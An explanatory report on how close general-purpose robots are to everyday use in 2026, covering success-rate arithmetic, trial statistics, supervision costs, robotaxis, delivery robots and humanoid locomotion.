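# How far general-purpose robots are from everyday use, task by task

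## What counts as autonomy, success and deployment

A general-purpose robot is one that can do many different physical tasks, including in places and with objects that nobody specifically prepared it for. Very few robots fit that description. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an International Federation of Robotics count of five million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, and most of those repeat one routine in one spot, such as welding the same joint on a car frame. The newer robots meant for a wider range of tasks are often humanoids, meaning robots with a torso, arms and a roughly human layout, on either legs or a wheeled base.

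Progress towards general-purpose robots has been uneven. Driverless cars carry paying passengers, and wheeled robots and drones deliver restaurant meals in several cities, but tidying an unfamiliar room is still harder for robots. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoids, published results from 30 homes in which its robots had never trained. Their tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, Market Business News reports. That was a big improvement on the 9% achieved by a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, but a household that relied on the robot would still find more than four jobs in ten unfinished.

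In robotics, navigation means getting from one place to another while avoiding obstacles, and manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. Manipulation includes grasping, which means taking hold of an object securely enough to lift and move it. It also includes dexterous manipulation, which covers tasks that need fine control of contact, such as inserting a plug, tying a lace, using a tool or turning an object in the hand. Robots' general abilities to perceive and plan have improved faster than their ability to manipulate, according to Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Measuring that gap takes care because companies and journalists use "autonomous", "success" and "deployment" loosely.

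### Who controls the robot

Engineers program every movement of a scripted robot in advance. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts these robots at Level 0 of its scale. They work in fenced cells and are fast and precise as long as parts always arrive in the same position. Many humanoid stunts are also scripted. According to Figure, as reported in The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, jumps and dances have mostly followed motions planned offline, which fail if an object shifts.

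In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. In November 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree showed humanoids copying the punches, somersaults and finger movements of people wearing sensor straps and gloves, with a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds, according to UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026). Companies use teleoperation both to get work done and to record examples that a robot can later learn from.

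An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling its movements and without a fixed script. The same robot can switch between autonomy, human control and scripted movement in a day. The company 1X says that its home robot NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder or unfamiliar jobs. For a robot like that, being labeled autonomous matters less than the number of interventions, which are the times a person has to help, correct or restart it.

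Much of the autonomous manipulation in 2026 runs on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs robot movements. Boston Dynamics' *Large behavior models Atlas find new footing* describes a model of this kind that also takes in sensor readings of the robot's own body. It sends commands to the whole of Atlas, the company's humanoid, 30 times a second. Developers commonly train these models on teleoperated examples, then fine-tune them by training them further on examples of one task.

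Fine-tuning makes it important to know what a robot's training covered. Transfer means applying a learned skill to new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. A zero-shot test is one for which the model received no training data, but the term alone doesn't specify what was new. In Figure's trials, the homes were new, but Figure had already trained its robots on the tasks elsewhere.

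### Epoch AI's five stages

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report for the research group Epoch AI, is the broadest attempt to separate what robots can do from publicity. Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks from industry, households and navigation. For each task they looked for the robot that did it best, whether it was a humanoid, a fixed arm, a wheeled cart or a drone, but excluded scripted and teleoperated machines. They then placed the task in one of five stages based on the robot's reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new places and objects.

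| Stage | What robots have done |
|---|---|
| Early research | Shown only fragments of the task, with core abilities unproven even in controlled settings |
| Significant limits in lab | Shown individual skills, but under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability |
| Pilot deployment | Done real work in a limited area or number of sites, often with close supervision |
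| Production deployment | Done routine commercial work that meets the quality and safety standards of its field and has proven economic value |

Ignoring the robot's shape is the right choice for judging whether a machine can do a given job, but it means that high ratings on many tasks do not show that a general-purpose robot exists, since a different machine may have earned each one. The evidence is also uneven. Much of it comes from companies' own videos, and where nobody publishes failure rates, as with underwater inspection vehicles, Rivière and Denain infer high reliability from years of commercial use. Such use is fair evidence that customers find the robots worth paying for, but weaker evidence of how often a person has to step in.

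Publicity blurs the line between pilot and production more often than any other. BMW says that a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in ten months at its plant in South Carolina. This was real work, but one robot model did one job at one plant, behind extra safety barriers and partitions. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes humanoid deployments in general as closer to targeted pilots than to production.

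### How a demonstration can flatter a robot

A video proves that a robot did something at least once. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, from Second Thoughts, points out that it may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene that avoids whatever the robot cannot yet handle. Editing can hide pauses and fumbles, and speeding up the footage can hide how slowly the robot works. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying videos that ran at up to ten times real speed.

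Some robots shown in public are controlled remotely by a person. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, where Elon Musk told guests the robots would walk among them. Tesla had apparently hired operators to control them remotely, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that most humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores, according to The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*.

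Manufacturers often don't say whether the robot in a video is autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten manufacturers' videos in October 2026 and found that three, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous, while five had no statement either way. Ten videos is a small sample, and a label is only the manufacturer's own claim.

It is harder to spot when a robot has been trained on the same objects that appear in a video. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, filmed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key. The robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had been trained on those particular locks. The video is evidence only that the robot can open that door. Their rule is to assume that a skill does not transfer to other objects unless someone has explicitly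 shown that it does.

A long uncut broadcast removes some of these doubts. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids turning packages label-down onto a conveyor belt. The totals in the title of techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* work out to about one package every three seconds. Figure said nobody was steering the robots, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. But the belt ran in a closed loop at Figure's own site, so the same parcels kept coming round, and several robots took turns. Viewers saw misjudged grips and dropped bags. The run is good evidence of endurance, but the total doesn't show how many packages landed label-down.

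Independent tests would settle such questions, but few exist. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found in October 2026 that almost nobody outside the companies had evaluated the top American robot models.

### From single steps to whole tasks

A success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. An attempt may be a single grasp or an entire bedroom, and the criterion is often vaguer than it sounds. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, put it down on the table and tipped it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing the criterion down in detail beforehand and having someone who didn't write it judge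 the attempts.

Results also depend on whether a test gives partial credit or measures whole-task success, which counts an attempt only if the robot completes every step. In the same paper, a pair of robot arms had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One trained controller picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the job in only four, a whole-task success rate of 17%. Partial results help a developer see that the trouble starts after the flip, but whole-task success is the relevant figure for someone who wants the robot to make breakfast. The gap was smaller in a simulated humanoid test of November 2026, where the best language model scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and fully completed 61 of 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

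Long tasks are hard because a robot can fail at any step. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. One of Figure's robots has unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. A robot that gets each of 61 steps right 99% of the time would finish such a job in 54% of attempts, or 94% if it got each step right 99.9% of the time.

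| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

The same formula can also estimate the success rate per step from the rate for whole tasks. If the jobs in Figure's 30 homes took about 20 steps each, a whole-task success rate of 56% would mean the robots got roughly 97% of the steps right. A robot can therefore look competent for minutes at a time and still fail almost half its jobs.

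A robot completes far more long jobs if it can correct its own failed steps. If it notices and corrects a failed step with probability r, its chance of getting past that step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When p is 99%, correcting half of its failures raises the share of 61-step jobs it completes from 54% to 74%. Correcting nine in ten raises the success rate to 99.9% for each step and 94% for the whole job, the same improvement as cutting the original error rate tenfold. Recovery only helps with failures the robot can undo, such as a towel slipping out of the gripper, and not with those it can't, such as a glass falling to the floor.

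Real steps are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. Agia lists compounding errors among the main threats to reliability. A crooked grasp, for instance, makes the next placement harder. Steps also differ in difficulty. In 18 of its 19 failed runs, the pancake controller did not pick up the pancake after flipping it. Fixing that step would have improved the result far more than small gains in the other steps.

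### How much a few trials can prove

All of this assumes that p is known, but measuring it takes many trials. If a robot's true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So even after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 20 perfect trials, the failure rate could still be about 15%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a slightly stricter two-sided interval and puts the lowest plausible success rate after 20 out of 20 at 83.2%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

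With ten trials, the 95% interval around a success rate near 50% extends about 30 percentage points either way, as *RoboLab* (2026) calculates for its own simulated tests. Narrowing it to ten points either way takes about 100 trials, and narrowing it to five takes about 380. Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes around 356 trials of each.

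Researchers rarely run that many trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which robot arms move objects between bins, includes a survey of 13 well-known papers on learned robot control. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. Trial counts are low mostly because a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt. According to Understanding Robots, the robotics company Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots.

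More trials in the same room would not remove all the uncertainty, because a confidence interval accounts for chance under fixed conditions but not for a move to a different kitchen. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a particular set of starting positions. When they repeated the test from those positions after a reorganisation of the lab, the controller failed all eight times. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, changing which side the camera and the bin were on shifted one model's completion rate by 22 points.

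In continuous work, each job starts from whatever state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, states that treating the jobs within one run as independent trials therefore understates the uncertainty. So a thousand picks in one long shift are weaker evidence than a thousand spread over many days and sites.

### Supervision and speed

Robot failures matter to a business mainly because they take up people's time. If a robot makes 60 picks an hour and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure, a 96% success rate means 2.4 failures and 4.8 minutes of work an hour, so one person can look after at most about 12 robots. At 99.9%, the robot fails once in almost 17 hours and the limit rises to about 500, though someone watching the two robots for ten minutes would see little difference between them.

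Whether having one person supervise twelve robots saves labor depends on how fast people do the work themselves. At 96% success, each pick takes on average 4.8 seconds of a person's attention. Arkhangelskiy puts the human pace for moving items between bins at about 2.7 seconds each, so for that kind of work the supervisor would get more done by moving the items by hand. At 99.9% success, the attention needed per pick falls to about an eighth of a second.

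These are upper limits, because failures bunch together, people have to walk between machines, and two minutes may be optimistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 40% of failed picks by early warehouse picking arms needed a person, who had to pause the line, and that the average recovery took about six minutes. They report that several companies reached 99% picking success and often found that this was still not enough to be profitable. Even scripted factory robots, which rarely miss, need roughly one technician for every 12 to 20 machines. Openly available VLAs need far more help. *The VLA Reality Check*, a summary of an April 2026 talk on the bin-picking benchmark, gives a mean of about four minutes between human assists. At two minutes per assist, one person could handle two or three robots.

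Slowness is less of a problem than failure, because a failing robot takes up a person's time, while an owner can get more work from slow robots by running them overnight or buying more of them. Rivière and Denain estimate that autonomous robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for this. The longer day closes only part of the gap. Twenty hours is two and a half eight-hour shifts, so a robot that takes three times as long as a person produces about 83% of one worker's daily output, and one that takes ten times as long produces 25%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the robot costs to run. The argument is stronger at home, where laundry can take all afternoon while the house is empty. It fails for cooking or the work of a nursing aide, where Second Thoughts notes that a slow-motion robot would be of little use.

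Twenty hours a day is also more than some robots have managed. The humanoid at BMW's plant ran for about 1,250 hours in ten months, or about four hours per calendar day. Night work saves labour only if the robot can work unattended. A robot making 60 picks an hour with 96% success would need help every 25 minutes on average.

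## Navigation: delivery robots, driverless cars, drones and warehouse vehicles

Driverless taxis run for much longer without help than robots that pick things up. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. Other robots that navigate on their own deliver meals, carry hospital supplies, haul rock out of mines and inspect pipelines. Nearly all of them work in mapped or closed-off places, and many have people on call to help.

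### How a robot finds its way

Many times a second, a navigating robot senses its surroundings, estimates its position, predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do, plans a path and follows it. When its software cannot determine a safe action, the robot stops or requests help from a person.

Navigation systems usually combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Software uses the readings to work out the position and speed of each object and which ground is free to drive on. Fog and heavy rain weaken the signal, and lidar can miss a glass wall. Even when the sensors work perfectly, the software may treat a flooded road as a flat one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded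 streets.

A robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but the errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres. Most robots therefore compare what their sensors detect with a stored map and choose the position where the two fit best. Satellite positioning helps outdoors, though it can be metres out between tall buildings, and it is little use indoors or under water. Matching against a map goes wrong where many places look alike, as in a long hotel corridor, or where the place has changed since it was mapped. It also requires a map of each new city before a robot can work there. Waymo planned to begin its preparations for Germany by mapping the streets and running test drives with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

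Prediction means estimating where each moving object could be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait or step out, so the software gives each possibility a probability. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare situations that have special rules. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In November 2026 one of its cars tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic.

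The planner then scores possible paths on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. Giving risk too little weight makes the robot dangerous, while giving it too much leaves the robot sitting still because no path looks acceptable. Robots can also block each other, as some stalled robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

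Following the path is the most mature step. A controller compares the robot's actual position with the planned one and keeps correcting the steering and speed. This fails when the wheels lose their grip or meet something they can't climb. Rivière and Denain report that pavement delivery robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

How safe it is to stop depends mostly on speed. A robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. Assuming a half-second reaction time, a hospital carrier moving at 3 km/h and braking gently at 1 m/s² stops in less than a metre, while a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres from 25 mph and about 85 metres from 65 mph. The carrier can handle almost any uncertainty by stopping, but a car on a freeway has to detect trouble much earlier, and stopping in its lane would create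 a new hazard.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo is the largest driverless taxi operator in the United States. In early December 2026, it served 15 markets and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Its fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February to roughly 4,000 in October. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

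Robotaxi service areas are large for robots, but they total only about 4,500 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the area of the United States. A September breakdown by Bloomberg, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), shows more than 1,200 cars covering over 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, and just over 50 cars covering 130 square kilometres in Houston. The areas for the twelve largest fleets add up to about 3,900 square kilometres. Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles, or about 650 square kilometres, in five places within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

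Inside those areas, the cars crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and the company compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
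| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The company's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which helps explain the difference. Careful driving does a lot to avoid collisions at intersections, but it can't always stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

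This is Waymo's own analysis, but the crash data come from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, and other researchers can check them. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison at 56.7 million miles.

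The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. The rule of three from the previous section also applies to miles. Waymo drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so its true rate there is probably below 0.045 serious-injury crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. It drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so its true rate there could be as high as 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and the Atlanta data alone can't show that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

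Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the company has had the most trouble. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because the software had several times failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already restricted Waymo once after similar incidents in May, and the company had made corrections. On 11 November the DMV barred it from every freeway in the state. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

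Work zones are hard because they disrupt several steps of the loop at once. The map is out of date, cones replace the lane markings, and workers walk where people normally don't. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not show up in the company's crash rates. Those statistics, though strong evidence about ordinary city driving, are weak evidence about rare situations in which a mistake could kill a road worker.

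### The people on call

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a specific question, an agent answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. The median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

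In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in the Philippines. The fleet was driving about four million miles a week. If all its cars needed help as often as those in California did later that year, they would make about 117 stops an hour, fewer than two per agent. The workload may be heavier, since a car can perhaps get an answer without stopping, but one person can evidently look after dozens of cars on an ordinary day.

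Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. During the San Francisco power cut, they got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company paused the service in the area and has since changed the software to give cars information about regional outages and make them ask less often. The average number of requests is therefore a poor guide to staffing. A fleet needs either enough people for its worst hour or software that can handle that hour without them, and asking for less help is only an improvement if the cars' own decisions are good.

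Outsiders have trouble checking how much help other companies' cars receive. An investigation by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) found large differences in safety practices and what it called a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote staff. The cars also need people to clean and charge them, and they drive many miles that earn nothing. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second.

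### Pavement robots and delivery drones

Delivery robots face an easier version of the same problem because they are light, travel at about 7 km/h and can usually stop without endangering anyone. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain placed food delivery at the pilot stage because robots were completing real orders, but only in small zones within a few cities. Starship's wheeled robots, for example, were delivering for Uber Eats in parts of Japan.

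The geographical part of that judgement has become outdated fastest. The American company Serve Robotics had 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals by November, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It had just opened its first service abroad, on Australia's Gold Coast. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said 99.9% of the deliveries its robots pick up reach the customer.

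That figure counts all completed deliveries, including those that needed human help. Trained supervisors are available while the robots work and can step in, according to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot*. If a person frees a robot from a flower bed and it then reaches the customer, the delivery still counts as a success. Without the number of interventions, nobody outside the company can calculate how many robots one supervisor can manage.

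Serve's finances also suggest that the pilot rating is still right, even though the service now covers far more than a handful of cities. Serve Robotics (2026) had deployed more than 2,000 robots by August, but an average of only 792 made deliveries each day in the second quarter. Revenue was about $45 per active robot per day, while the direct costs of the service were about $167. Advertising made up nearly half of the revenue from food delivery. Costs have fallen since then, and daily deliveries for the DoorDash and Grubhub apps more than tripled between the end of June and the end of September. But total revenue fell from $3.2 million to $2.8 million, and Serve had earlier cut its forecast because Uber Eats was sending it fewer orders than expected. The robots can make deliveries, but Serve has not yet shown that they can do so for less than a person on a bicycle.

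Drones avoid most of what makes streets difficult, including pedestrians, kerbs and parked cars. Practitioners told Rivière and Denain that drones were highly reliable and much faster than ground robots. But even high-endurance drones can fly for only about two hours, wind and storms can ground drones, and regulators limit where and how they fly. In February, Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, was delivering in Charlotte with DoorDash, and Zipline was delivering in Dallas and in Pea Ridge, Arkansas. Rivière and Denain considered both services pilot programmes.

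### Warehouses, hospitals, mines and the sea

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, which would make it by far the largest user of mobile robots in this section, but most of them have little autonomy. The typical machine is a low platform that slides under a set of shelves and carries it to a worker. It finds its position from markers on the floor, and a central computer directs it. People stay out of the area while the robots are moving. This design removes the hardest parts of navigation, since the markers replace mapping and the robots don't have to predict how people will move. Proteus, a newer Amazon robot, moves loads of up to 400 kilograms among people. It travels at roughly 4 km/h and stays on one floor.

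Hospitals can't clear their corridors for robots, so the robots have to be slow and cautious. Aethon's T3 carriers travel between floors at less than 3 km/h. Moxi, which makes routine deliveries for clinical staff, was working in more than 25 American hospital facilities in July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Serve bought Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, in January, and in the first half of the year seven hospitals extended their contracts for several years. Renewals are better evidence of usefulness than a launch announcement, because a hospital that has used a robot for a year knows how often its nurses have to help it.

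Mining companies have gone further than hospitals, with much bigger machines. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of driverless trucks that haul material around remote mines with little human oversight. A mine operator can keep the public out, maintain its own roads and control nearly everything else that moves on the site, which no taxi company can do in a city.

Rivière and Denain class underwater navigation, for tasks such as filming pipes and monitoring the seabed, as already in production, even though the vehicles work in places that nobody controls. The vehicles can't use satellite positioning, so they estimate their position from their own movement and from sound signals. Open water has few obstacles and almost no traffic. One of these vehicles, Hydrus, costs $45,000, dives to 300 metres and runs for two hours on a battery. Its speed is 1.5 knots, or 2.8 km/h, which is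 a slow walking pace. Rivière and Denain mistakenly convert this to about 7 km/h. Its manufacturer, Advanced Navigation, reports savings of up to 75% on certain tasks. A slow robot can still save money because the alternative is often a diver or a crewed ship.

Hydrus only has to observe, so the production rating does not cover tightening a valve or clearing debris from a pipe. Mobile robots in general succeed at jobs that consist of going somewhere and carrying or filming something, partly because small position errors rarely matter in these jobs.

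### Doors, lifts and unmapped buildings

Indoor navigation often requires a robot to open doors, which is a manipulation task. The robot has to grasp a handle, turn it, and pull or push the door while moving out of the way. Three of the 15 challenges in the Humanoid Olympics, a list the roboticist Benjie Holson drew up in 2025 to stretch the state of the art, were about opening doors, according to Understanding AI.

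Companies mostly change the building so that robots don't have to open doors or press lift buttons. They use automatic doors and lifts that take a robot's request through a software connection. At Narita Airport in Japan, self-driving wheelchairs made by WHILL use such a connection to carry passengers between floors. The wheelchairs avoid people and obstacles but may be following predetermined routes. A robot from Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, and Mobile-Aloha, a two-armed research robot, have both used lifts without a connection in demonstrations, at less than a fifth of a person's speed.

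Rivière and Denain rated carrying a person through a large building as being at the pilot stage. Different robots had done most parts of the job, which includes opening doors and changing floors, but no single robot had done all of it. Most also worked in buildings that someone had already mapped. An operator can map one hospital and use the map for years, but a robot that visits a different building for every job would have to navigate without a map made in advance.

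Research robots can follow directions through unfamiliar places some of the time. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-legged robot that follows written directions using a camera and no prior map. A vision-language-action model turned the directions and images into short commands, such as moving forward by 75 centimetres, and a separate controller moved the legs. The robot succeeded in 88% of real-world trials across 25 instructions in workplaces, homes and outdoor areas, and in 75% of trials with the more complex instructions. Even the overall failure rate, about one trip in eight, would be too high for a hospital porter, and these trips did not require the robot to open doors.

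## Walking robots: balance, heat, battery life and falls

Nearly all the robots in the previous section roll, fly or swim. A robot on legs also has to stay upright, and the humanoids of 2015 fell over constantly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than the human record. But walking robots are still poorly suited to a full day's work near people, because their motors overheat, their batteries run down and they can fall on someone if the power fails.

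### Learning to walk in simulation

Engineers used to program walking robots with equations for a simplified version of the body, for instance by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Most now use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error inside a physics simulator. Dozens of times a second, the network receives the angles and speeds of the simulated robot's joints, the tilt of its body and its target walking speed. It outputs a target position for each joint, and the simulator calculates how the body would move. The training software adds points for keeping to the right speed and deducts them for falling or straining the motors, then adjusts the network to make high-scoring moves more likely. Early attempts end in a fall almost at once, but simulated falls cause no damage, and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at the same time.

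A simulator never matches a real robot exactly. The floor may be more slippery than the engineers assumed, or a motor slower to respond, so engineers vary the simulated physics at random during training. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), 1,024 simulated copies of the G1, a small humanoid made by Unitree, practised in 20-second episodes. The researchers varied the friction more than threefold, added up to 3 kg to the torso or removed up to 1 kg, and pushed each robot every five seconds. A controller that keeps the robot upright under all these conditions has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose physics probably fall somewhere within the range. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 4,096 copies, and the resulting controllers ran on a physical humanoid without further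 training.

Figure trained the balance controller of Helix 02, the system behind its 61-step dishwasher run, in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, so each simulated second added about 56 hours of practice. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the controller learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Training a robot for basic walking takes far less computing. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoid models in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with rough ground and pushes included in the training.

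Walking robots also needed better motors. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered electric motors with some give in them for legged robots, told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors breaks whenever a learned controller makes a mistake.

Training prepares a robot only for the kinds of situation included in the simulator. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. The robot performs its routine well until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Adding random kerbs to the simulation helps with kerbs, but real buildings vary in many other ways. In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their flagship humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, answered "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently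 left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved for its Atlas humanoid either.

### Races and records

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in the last event of the World Humanoid Robot Games on 26 August 2026. The widely reported time of 8.86 seconds came from an earlier round, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives the previous year's best time.

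The half-marathon winner in April was Lightning, a robot made by the phone company Honor. An Honor engineer credited the robot's 95-centimetre legs and liquid cooling (The Straits Times, *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides*, 2026). Reliability has improved as well as speed. In 2025, only six of the 21 robots that started the race finished it (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026).

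The robots in the 2026 half-marathon had a lot of help. About 60% ran under remote control, and teams could change batteries along the way. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that even the winner followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. A remote-controlled Lightning finished faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but lost because the organisers added 20% to the times of remote-controlled robots. It had crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish and needed help to get back up.

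Ordinary humanoids are much slower than these racing machines. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightly modified G1 that steered itself in the August games. It ran the 100 metres in 24.3 seconds. In the 400 metres semi-final it drifted across its lane and fell after about five seconds. It came seventh out of 35 in the 1,500 metres, which only seven robots finished.

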